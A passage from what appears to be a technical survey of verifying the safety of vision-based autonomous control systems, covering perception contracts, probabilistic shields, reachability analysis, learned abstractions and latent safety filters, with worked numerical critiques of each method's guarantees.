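If gusts can push the car sideways by up to 0.1 m per step, every limit in the middle column falls by 0.2 m.

Hsieh and colleagues build contracts of this kind automatically. They divide the states into cells and, in each cell, use data to fit a linear relation between true and estimated values, which captures any systematic bias in the network. An optimizer then finds how far an estimate can be from the fitted value before it could break the invariant, and M(s) is a ball centred on the fitted value with a radius just below that distance. The program checker CBMC then confirms that the C code of the controller and the dynamics preserves the invariant for every estimate in these sets.

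They applied this to a simulated electric vehicle that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet, on three types of road at day and at dawn. The proof succeeded for the contract. To test conformance, they measured how often the network's output fell inside the set. With the finest division, into 160 cells, the rate was over 90% in several cells but close to zero in others, including those around the lane centre. The results for a robot driving between rows of crops showed the same pattern.

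The scores are low at the centre because Hsieh and colleagues used an invariant under which the tracking error may never grow (last column of the table), so a perfectly placed car is allowed no error at all. They argue that this matters little because the car is already where it should be, but the proof remains incomplete if the contract fails there. An invariant more like the one in the middle column would fix that. They also warn against reading the scores as probabilities of safety, because the test states were spread evenly, unlike a real car's.

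In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive the most permissive contract for the taxiing aircraft. Their model has a finite number of positions and headings, so an algorithm can work backward from the failures and forbid only the estimates that lead to one. If the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing right, the network may report "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" or the correct answer, because all three make the controller turn left. The other six outputs violate the contract. This is a more relevant standard than accuracy for testing a network, because it counts only the errors that lead to failure.

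A contract is harder to use while the vehicle is running, because M(s) depends on the true state. Miao and colleagues reverse the contract by taking, for each reading, the set of states in which that reading would be acceptable. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of those states. They tested this on simulated cruise control with six kinds of weather, three roads and three controllers. With exact readings, all 54 combinations were safe. With camera-based perception, all 45 combinations in rain or fog ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

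Miao and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety if the perception system conforms to the contract. In the experiment, however, they trained a network on about 5,000 examples to predict the sets of possible states, and the sets contained the true state for only 91.2% of the test data. They trace the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not contain the true state.

The theorem also requires states to be ranked by risk, so that any action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky one. This works for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough at 10 m is hard enough at 15 m. It does not work for the distance from the lane centre, which Miao and colleagues use as an illustration. In their example, a reading of 0.8 m satisfies the contract for any true offset from −0.6 to 1 m. The riskiest of these is 1 m, so the corrected controller moves the car 0.5 m to the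 left. If the true offset is −0.6 m, this takes the car out of the lane, to −1.1 m. The uncorrected controller would have moved it only 0.4 m and kept it just inside.

### Confusion matrices in a probabilistic model

A contract treats rare and common errors alike. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* instead replaces the camera and the network with perception error rates, taken from a confusion matrix, a table that counts the network's correct and incorrect classifications of the test images. For example, of 7,035 images of an aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network classified 2,139 as pointing left, a rate of 0.304.

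The error rates, the controller and the dynamics form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35° from the taxiway's direction within a given number of steps.

The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. Errors in the estimated position and heading make the controller turn it right with probability 0.266. The aircraft is then to the right of the centreline and pointing right, so another right turn would exceed the 35° limit. The controller makes that mistake with probability 0.037, so the probability of failure after two decisions is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Other routes to failure add almost nothing at this stage. Repeating the calculation gives about 5% after four decisions and nearly half after 30. These figures are high because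 the network gets only 62% of positions and 70% of headings right.

The researchers also added a check that rejects an image if the network's internal activity resembles its activity during earlier large errors. After a rejection, the aircraft takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The check reduced the probability of failure. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy was 66% for position and 76% for heading.

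PRISM's answer is exact for the Markov chain, but the chain treats errors in successive images as independent. If a shadow on the taxiway caused the first wrong turn and is still there in the next image, the probability of a second mistake could be far higher than 0.037. Ten rejections in a row could also be far more common than the rate of about 3 in 100 million expected for independent images.

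To account for the limited number of images, the researchers used FACT, a tool that turns the uncertainty in the rates into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. FACT could not get beyond a horizon of N = 4 within two hours, while PRISM handled N = 30 in under 0.1 seconds. For this analysis, the researchers also left out every error that never occurred in the data, which makes the intervals too narrow.

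### Estimation error as an opponent

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents RoVer-CoRe, which replaces the camera and the network with a state estimate ŝ = s + e, where s is the true state. An opponent chooses the error e within fixed bounds at every moment and tries to cause a failure. The method makes no assumption about how likely errors are.

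Let l(s) be the distance to the nearest unsafe state, negative inside the unsafe region. The value V(s, t) is the smallest l that the opponent can force between time t and the end of the run. If V is positive, the system is safe from that state whatever the errors do. At the final time, V equals l, and the method works backward from there on a grid of states. At each grid point it finds the error that reduces V fastest:

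min over e of ∇V · f(s, π(s + e))

where ∇V is the direction in which V increases most steeply. For a simple controller, the solver can compute this minimum exactly. For a neural network, a verification tool first bounds the actions that the network could take for any error within the limits, and the method assumes the worst of those. This keeps the result sound but makes it more cautious.

In the taxiing case, the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline. It turns at a rate of tan(−0.013 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂), where p̂ is the estimated offset in metres and θ̂ the estimated heading in radians. Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from a test set of simulator images. They could verify 20 seconds of taxiing, starting on the centreline, with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, this controller was no longer safe, but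 controllers with other coefficients were.

If the errors stay constant, the aircraft settles where the commanded turn is zero. A constant heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6°) then shifts it by 0.1 × 0.44/0.013, or 3.4 m. This shift grows as the controller's heading coefficient increases relative to its position coefficient. With one of the unsafe controllers that Lin and colleagues examined, the aircraft drifted off course in this way while its estimated state was aligned with the centreline.

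The other case is a lunar rover that drives at night. While its headlights are off, the possible error in its position grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Switching them on resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. The method computes how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, so the rover can switch on its headlights only when it has to.

For comparison, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random errors. These runs missed many of the unsafe states because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. On a simpler rover problem, they also tested NNV, a tool that tracks sets of reachable states. The region NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region their own method could not prove safe, and the ratio grew with the length of the run. With 100 grid points per dimension, each quantity added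 to the state makes their method's calculation 100 times larger.

### Image generators that a verifier can process

The remaining option is to keep the perception network and replace only the camera with a small neural network that generates the image for a given state. A verifier can then start from a range of states, bound the images this generator can produce, bound the actions the controller takes in response, and compute a range of next states.

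Early versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate an image from the state and some random numbers. The random numbers account for differences between images of the same state. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that these numbers have no physical meaning. Nobody knows what range corresponds to real conditions, so verifiers allow a wide range and have to cover many images that the camera would never produce.

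Their own generator has no random input, so it draws exactly one image per state. They trained it to match the real image, particularly the pixels that affect the controller, and to make the controller choose the same action as it would on the real image. On mountain car, the second requirement reduced the average difference in action from 0.248 to 0.018, although the images became slightly less accurate.

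The tests used controllers trained by reinforcement learning on three standard control tasks and a simulated braking task. For the same starting states, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times wider with a GAN. Even so, the proofs cover only 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds of pole balancing and 2 seconds of braking. Within an 800-second limit, the method decided 92% of the starting states for pole balancing but only 44% for braking. Geng and colleagues estimate that 67 to 78% of the unnecessary width in the bounds came from the image generator and the controller, and the rest from the dynamics.

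Narrower bounds are an advantage only if the variation they exclude does not occur in practice. In the three standard tasks, the simulator draws the same image whenever the state is the same, so the bounds exclude no real variation. On a road, however, an obstacle at the same distance looks different at noon and at dusk.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore reintroduce the variation as a physical quantity, the altitude of the sun. Their generator takes the state and this altitude, from 0 to 90°, as inputs, so the proof covers a known range of conditions. They tested it on emergency braking in front of a stationary obstacle, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The starting states form a grid of 10,000 cells, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, and each run lasts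 up to 11.9 seconds.

Their procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a crash. For cells where it finds none, it tries to prove that the vehicle always stops in time. It works forward from the starting states and, where that fails, also backward from the collision.

| Image generator | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours | Similarity to simulator images |
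|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 | 0.449 |
| Colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 | 0.823 |

A similarity of 1 would mean identical images. The procedure had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the undecided cells. An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale problem undecided.

Most of the crashes have little to do with vision. The vehicle can brake at 7.93 m/s² at most, so it needs at least v²/15.86 meters to stop from a speed of v m/s. In about 32% of the grid, the available distance is shorter than that, and the vehicle would crash even with perfect perception.

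The complete result is for the generator with less realistic images, and the more realistic generator has so far allowed only a partial result. The perception network involves a similar trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. The original type of network uses a mechanism called attention, which verifiers handle poorly, so the colour result uses a simpler network instead. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours per network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simple network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size, although the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately. In all these tests, the controller also receives the exact speed, so it still relies on an oracle for one of the two state variables.

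### From the substitute to the camera

The central objection to all these proofs is that they hold only for the model substituted for the perception system. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees that their generator matches the camera, and they measured its accuracy only on simulated images. Geng and colleagues likewise limit their certificates to the substitute model.

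Given a contract, it remains only to establish that the perception system's estimates conform to it, which engineers can test image by image without driving the vehicle. But these tests give an error rate, and the proof needs every estimate to conform. If 3,000 independent test images all conform, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 72 an hour for a car that processes 20 images a second. The contract also may not hold in places where it hasn't been tested.

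Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always choose error bounds large enough to cover everything the system will encounter, though this makes the system more cautious. But engineers still need a way to find those bounds, and the proof may fail with bounds that large, as it did for the original taxiing controller.

Păsăreanu and colleagues seem to avoid the problem altogether by computing a version of their contract that depends only on the estimates and using it as a runtime monitor. As long as the sequence of estimates satisfies this contract, the aircraft is safe, however wrong the estimates are. They used PRISM to confirm that the monitored system never failed in the model.

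This works because the estimates determine the controller's commands, and in this model the starting position and the commands determine exactly where the aircraft is. With three positions and three headings, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination that the aircraft can safely reach. In effect, it tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, without using the camera as evidence of its position. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the dynamics model and no longer on the perception system. If wind could turn the aircraft, the monitor would have to allow for several possible positions at once, like a shield based on belief supports, and might soon have no safe estimate left to accept. Even without wind, the probability that the estimates violate the monitor's condition approaches 1 as runs get longer, and the aircraft needs a fallback action when they do.

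Geng and colleagues suggest statistically bounding how far real runs stray from runs with the substitute, but leave this to future work. The run-level version of conformal prediction could supply the bound. If the substitute system were then proved to stay further from danger than this bound, the real system would be safe with the chosen probability. The deviation must be small for this to be useful, and on the braking task it already averages 4.45% of the state range.

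The objection is weaker when verification finds a failure. If the substitute crashes, engineers can take the starting state and the sequence of errors or images that led to the crash and try to reproduce it on the real system. They learn either that the real system has a fault or that the substitute is inaccurate in that case. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned world models carry over to real systems. A proof of safety gives engineers no such case to test, and it does not show whether the real perception system makes errors that the substitute cannot produce.

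Each of these proofs applies to one fixed policy, so it has to be redone whenever reinforcement learning changes the policy. The table of error rates and an image generator trained only on images can stay the same. A contract has to change, because which errors are tolerable depends on how the controller responds to them. Redoing this work on the small taxiing models takes from a fraction of a second to about 80 seconds, so a team could repeat it throughout training. Verification at the level of images took 1,043 GPU-hours for one braking controller, so it is practical only for the final policy.

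## Facts and states that are themselves learned

In the methods discussed so far, a person chooses the symbolic state and the perception system estimates it. More of this description can be learned. A network can supply the probability that a fact in a safety rule is true, training can produce the states themselves, or a robot can check safety in a network's internal representation, which has no named quantities. As more of the description is learned, less of the guarantee is a proof about the true state.

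### Hand-written rules over uncertain facts

In a probabilistic logic shield, a person writes the safety rules and a neural network supplies the probability of each fact in them, much as noisy labelling functions do for reward machines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. In its driving example, the network gives a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives accelerating toward an obstacle a 0.9 probability of causing a crash. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

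The shield multiplies the probability that the policy gives to each action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescales the results:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator is the sum of these products over all actions, which is also the probability that the original policy acts safely. Suppose the vehicle can only accelerate or brake, braking is always safe, and the policy is undecided:

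| Action | Policy | Probability safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Brake | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The products add up to 0.64. With the shield, the probability of acting safely rises from 0.64 to about 0.84.

This shield blocks an action only if the action has zero probability of being safe, unlike a shield with a risk threshold δ. In an example where the policy accelerates with probability 0.95 and accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, the shielded policy still accelerates with probability 0.84.

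Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. Let X be the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy. That policy acts safely with probability E[X], and the shielded one with probability E[X²]/E[X]. The second is at least as large because the mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean. But X comes from the network and the hand-written rules, so the theorem compares the policies' estimated safety, which may differ from their actual safety on the road.

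The theorem applies to real driving only if the network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that an obstacle is present in 80% of the cases where the network outputs 0.8. Suppose a vehicle must swerve left or right. The network outputs a probability of 0.1 that the left is blocked and 0.6 that the right is, but the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. A policy that chooses each side with probability 0.5 is safe with probability 0.65. The shield raises the probability of swerving left to 0.69, which lowers the true probability of safety to 0.55.

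ProbLog also treats facts as independent unless the rules connect them. Suppose a manoeuvre fails only if the lanes on both sides are blocked, and the network gives each lane a 0.1 probability of being blocked. ProbLog would calculate the risk of failure as 0.01, but if the usual cause is an accident that blocks both lanes at once, the real risk is close to 0.1. A person has to notice such a connection before they can write it into the rules.

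### What the experiments tested

The reweighting formula is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can adjust the policy with the shield in place. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is large when the shielded policy is likely to act unsafely. The penalty uses the safety probabilities of all the actions, so the policy can learn to avoid dangerous ones without trying them.

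Yang and colleagues trained agents on two versions each of three games, with five runs per version. In Stars, the agent collects stars and must avoid fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, a car must stay off the grass. For comparison, they used ordinary PPO and a shield like that of Hunt and colleagues, which rejects unsafe actions and needs each sensor probability rounded to 0 or 1. The table gives the violations during training, on a scale they set separately for each task.

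| Task | No shield | Rejecting shield, exact sensors | Rejecting shield, noisy sensors | Probabilistic shield, exact sensors | Probabilistic shield, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
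| Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield did better than the rejecting one on five of the six tasks. The rejecting shield did about as well with noisy sensors as with exact ones, so the table doesn't really support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that rounding the sensor values harms safety. There was little noise, since the sensor networks were more than 99% accurate on a validation set of 100 images, though nobody tested their calibration.

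Most of the remaining violations also occurred with exact sensors, so they must come from the rules. The racing rules, for example, ignore the car's momentum. On the two tracks, the penalty seems to explain much of the advantage, because violations with exact sensors rose from 0.21 and 0.17 to 0.58 and 0.32 without it. The penalty made no difference in Pacman.

Rules that look further ahead prevent more violations, but they soon become too slow to evaluate. In Pacman, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57. With four steps, the shield needs 40 sensor values instead of 4, and one evaluation takes 27 seconds instead of 0.01.

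### Shielding behaviours that last several steps

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this cost by learning the long-term part. Their agent chooses among options, which are behaviours that run for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of an option o is the average, over the ways it could unfold, of the product of its single-step safety probabilities. It satisfies the equation

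P(safe | s, o) = average of P(safe | s, a) · [e(s′) + (1 − e(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)]

where e(s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′. The shield then reweights options by the same formula as single actions.

If no option lasts longer than N steps, applying this equation repeatedly provably gives the exact answer after at most N rounds. The calculation needs the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have, so in practice a neural network called a safety critic learns the values from observed steps. No theorem bounds the critic's error.

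The product also assumes that the risks of successive steps are independent. Suppose an option takes ten steps to pass a parked van, and each step is safe with probability 0.95 because a pedestrian may be standing behind the van. The product is 0.60, but if all ten risks come from the same pedestrian, the option is safe with probability 0.95. Underestimating safety is cautious here, but it can also make a long, safe detour look worse than a short, risky route.

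Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two simulated city maps. On the map where the vehicle sometimes accidentally repeats its last move, training with a critic that learned alongside the policy led to 75% fewer violations than shielding single actions. A critic trained beforehand reduced violations by 98%, though this figure apparently excludes those that occurred while collecting the critic's training data. The rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, so the tests show the benefit of looking further ahead but not how well the method works when facts are uncertain.

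### A finite set of states learned from data

Hand-written rules require a person to name the relevant facts. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, instead learn a finite model that a model checker can analyse. They record runs of a policy trained by ordinary deep reinforcement learning, then use these runs to train an encoder that assigns each state s one of a finite number of codes. They also use the runs to train a transition model over the codes and a simplified policy that chooses actions from the code alone. The guarantees apply only to this simplified, or distilled, policy.

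The question is how far the learned model departs from the real system. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, such as "unsafe", and every action leads from both with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. No experiment could then tell them apart by their labels. Exact bisimilarity is too much to ask of a learned model, so Delgrange and colleagues use a distance. It is the largest difference between two states in the value of any property that a certain logic can express, such as the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state. (The discount factor γ gives later failures less weight, as it does for rewards.)

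Let L be the average one-step mismatch. For each state and action that occurs under the distilled policy, it compares the probabilities of the next code in the real system and in the learned model, and takes the largest difference for any set of codes. The bisimulation bound is then

average distance between s and its code ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side, γL + γ²L + γ³L + …, is the sum of the discounted mismatches of all later steps. It also bounds the average difference in the discounted probability of failure.

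L is hard to measure directly because a run shows only one outcome of each action. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate a larger quantity. They run the distilled policy for T steps, look up the probability that the model gave to each code that followed, and average 1 minus that probability. The estimate is within d of its long-run value with data confidence c if

T ≥ ln(4/(1 − c)) / (2d²)

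For d = 0.01 and c = 0.995, this takes about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires independent samples. Consecutive steps of a run, however, depend on one another.

The estimate can be high even for a perfect model. If an action leads to each of two codes with probability 0.5 and the model predicts exactly these probabilities, L is zero but the estimate is 0.5.

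### When the bound exceeds one

In the 2021 experiments, the estimated mismatch mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.6. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) changed the training to reduce the terms of the bound directly. The new training distilled policies up to ten times faster and usually produced better models. They then computed the discounted probability of failing before an episode ends in each learned model. The bound column applies the formula to their estimates, with γ = 0.99.

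| Task | Codes | Estimated mismatch | Bisimulation bound | Failure value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or more gives no information. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.05, the estimated mismatch would have to be about 0.0005. A smaller γ also lowers the bound. Setting γ = 0.5 makes the bound equal to the mismatch, but then only the next few steps matter.

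The bisimulation inequality is proven, and the failure values are correct for the learned models, but together they do not yet guarantee anything useful about the real systems. The models may be much better than the bound implies, because the estimate also counts harmless randomness.

Even a small bound would hold only on average over the states that the policy visits. For any two states with the same code, the limit on their distance grows in inverse proportion to how often the policy visits them, so it is looser for dangerous states, which are usually rare. If each state accounts for a thousandth of the time, the limit is 2,000 times the average bound.

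The approach also still relies on a state oracle. The encoder received the simulator's state variables, not images, and it copied the labels into each code from a labelling function that is always correct. Learned codes in this form address unknown dynamics and continuous states more than unreliable perception. If the input came from a camera, someone would still have to establish that the "unsafe" label in the code correctly identifies unsafe states in the world.

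### Safety filters on a latent code

Robots that plan from images often use a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a latent code k (a list of numbers) and predicts the next code for any action. Verifiers use world models offline to generate images, but here the robot relies on one while it runs. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes the usual way to add a safety filter. A classifier learns from labelled examples which codes count as failures, and a second network learns a value V(k), the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The filter predicts the code that the proposed action leads to and switches to a safe policy if V is too low for that code.

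The filter here is a trained approximation, because the code, the dynamics, the failure set and V are all learned. V would amount to a proof if the dynamics and the calculation were exact, as it does in the reachability analysis of Lin and colleagues.

Training V cannot remove some of the filter's errors. The filter's decision depends only on the code and the action, so it must make the same decision about an action in any two states that have the same code. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, one of those decisions is wrong. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state this as a theorem in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, and it applies equally to classifiers, value functions and barrier functions. A second encoder can recover details that the first one discarded, but not information that was never in the observation, such as an object's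 speed when the observation is a single still image.

Latent filters can be proven safe if they keep large enough margins. Mootz and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that a barrier function on the code keeps the true system safe if its margin covers the error of the latent dynamics. A second margin must cover the differences between states that share a code. If the reference state for a code is 3 m from an obstacle and another reachable state with that code is 1 m away, the filter must allow for the 2 m difference. Computing either margin requires the true state, so the oracle is needed again.

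### How many safe actions a code forces the filter to refuse

Mootz and colleagues look for a measure that needs only logged actions labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Two images almost never produce the same code, so Mootz and colleagues group similar codes and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If one cell contains 50 safe actions and no unsafe ones, another has 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third has 20 safe and 10 unsafe, the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the data must refuse every action in the last two cells, including half of all the safe actions.

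They tested this on a ball that moves through a U-shaped maze. The encoder receives images along with the ball's exact position and velocity, but a block in the maze is visible only in the images. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

The comparison covers three sources for the code: an ordinary world model, a world model also trained on the safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. For each, a classifier scores how dangerous an action is, and conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most 2%. The calibration uses one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes, and the threshold is the 11th-lowest score.

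| | World-model code | Code trained with labels added | Separate safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted among those unsafe because of the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The world-model code left out almost all information about the block. The evaluation used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world-model code never made the right decision in both scenes of a pair, while the filter on the separate code did so in 86% of pairs. Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the filter on the separate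 code.

The 2% limit is an average over all unsafe actions, so the world-model filter could meet it while accepting 15% of those caused by the block.

The overlap does not explain all the refusals. A classifier that received the simulator's full state refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate code, so the quality of the classifier matters too. The overlap also depends on how finely the codes are grouped. With twice as many groups, it fell to 84–86% for the world-model code and 37% for the separate one. It is therefore useful for comparing codes, but it is not a fixed property of any of them.

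The 2% limit is a proved statistical guarantee, but it covers only a single action and assumes that the robot can always brake safely after a refusal. Adding up the risks over 60 actions gives 120%, which guarantees nothing. The calibration data come from random actions, so the guarantee does not extend to the planner's proposals. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Adapting to observed prediction errors

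A world model can also mispredict what happens next, and a value function trained on its predictions will reflect those errors. Cao and Bansal make the filter more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been inaccurate. At each step, they measure the distance between the code the model predicted and the code the encoder computes from the new observation. They use recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V it finds within that radius.

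Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. The radius at step t is the value that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors did not exceed. After each new observation, the method updates αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the intended share of misses, λ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next radius must cover 84% of past errors instead of 80%. Four hits in a row then return αₜ to 0.20.

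Over T steps, the actual share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT), which is 17/T for these settings. This bound holds without exchangeability, even if conditions change during the run, because repeated misses eventually push αₜ to zero or below, which makes the radius infinite and a miss impossible. But it limits only the average, so all the misses could fall in the few seconds before a collision.

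An infinite radius would stop the robot, so Cao and Bansal cap it using errors from recorded calibration runs. Their theorem for the capped radius is weaker. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the share of misses is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T in at least 95% of runs, or 47% for a run of 100 steps. This version does require new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can violate this requirement. They also state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The search for the lowest V is also approximate and may miss the worst code within the radius.

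The adaptive filter outperformed other filters in experiments. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A filter that relied on disagreement within a group of networks failed to react because the networks all made the same wrong prediction. The adaptive filter detected the errors and steered away in time. The researchers also replayed recorded throws, some of which had failed, on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

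This method cannot correct for information that the encoder discards. If the encoder omits the block, the predicted and observed codes both lack it, and the distance between them can stay small until the ball hits the block.

### Reducing a language model's transcript to predicates

For an agent that uses a language model to operate software, the full state includes the whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces the transcript to a few true-or-false predicates chosen by an engineer, such as "inside a protected directory". The engineer also lists the possible results of each type of call. From logs, the method estimates a range of probabilities for these results and computes an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm within T calls. A shield permits only calls that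 keep this limit within a chosen budget. The limit holds at a chosen confidence level for any language model behind the shield, and no unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 test episodes with seven controllers. The proof assumes that the predicate values are exact and that, once the predicates and the next call are known, nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next. A call that runs a script can violate the second assumption, because its effect depends on what the agent wrote into the script earlier. If such history can change the next-state probabilities at each call by at most η in total, the limit rises by at most Tη/2. For example, η = 0.01 over 20 calls raises the limit on the probability of harm by at most 0.1.

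## Changed conditions and deliberate attacks on perception

Every replacement for the state oracle depends on a claim about perception errors, such as that they stay below ε or occur at known rates. Engineers can check such a claim only in the conditions where they collected their data. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* points out that the shield itself alters those conditions by changing which states the agent visits. New weather, lighting or places change the error rates within each state, and an attacker can choose the error.

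### Rain, fog and a parked ambulance

The camera-based cruise control that Miao and colleagues tested failed in every run with rain or fog, even in the mildest of the five bad-weather settings. With their correction, all nine runs were safe in that setting, but only five of nine were safe in the heaviest rain and fog.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured how late a car recognizes a stop sign. In their simulations, a car approaches the sign at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and needs 25.55 m to stop on a dry road. The average confidence of five object detectors should reach 0.75 before the car gets that close. It easily reached that threshold in time in clear weather with an unobstructed sign. The table shows some of the bad cases.

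| Conditions | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it passes 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.55 m |
| Rain by day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree in front | 0.70 | 8 m |

A car at this speed covers 13.4 m during a one-second reaction time, so if it recognizes a sign at 13.55 m, it has almost no room to brake. Vassilev and colleagues picked these cases from about 2,000 scenarios, many of which caused no trouble. The rainy cases are worse than the table suggests, because every simulation used the dry-road stopping distance of about 26 m, while their formula gives 51 m for a wet road. Rain can make both the dynamics model and the perception model inaccurate at the same time.

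### Carrying a safety bound into a new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove a safety bound for one environment and then measure whether it still applies in another. They divide the true and estimated states into tiles, place the system in each tile many times, and count the estimates the perception system returns. Clopper–Pearson intervals turn these counts into lower and upper limits on each perception error rate. The controller and physics are known, so software can compute which tiles may come next.

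PRISM then finds p, the lowest probability of satisfying the safety rule across all error rates within the intervals and all possible next tiles. As with the belief envelope, the guarantee has two layers: with data confidence c, a run satisfies the rule with probability at least p.

The theorem requires the intervals for all states to be correct at once, but the algorithm divides the permitted 5% chance of error only among the outputs for a single state. Over 576 states, these chances total 28.8, which again gives no lower limit on c. The software also computes the possible next tiles from the corners of the current one, and a neural network controller may give more extreme outputs between those corners. However, Peper and colleagues found that their models covered all the real runs they examined.

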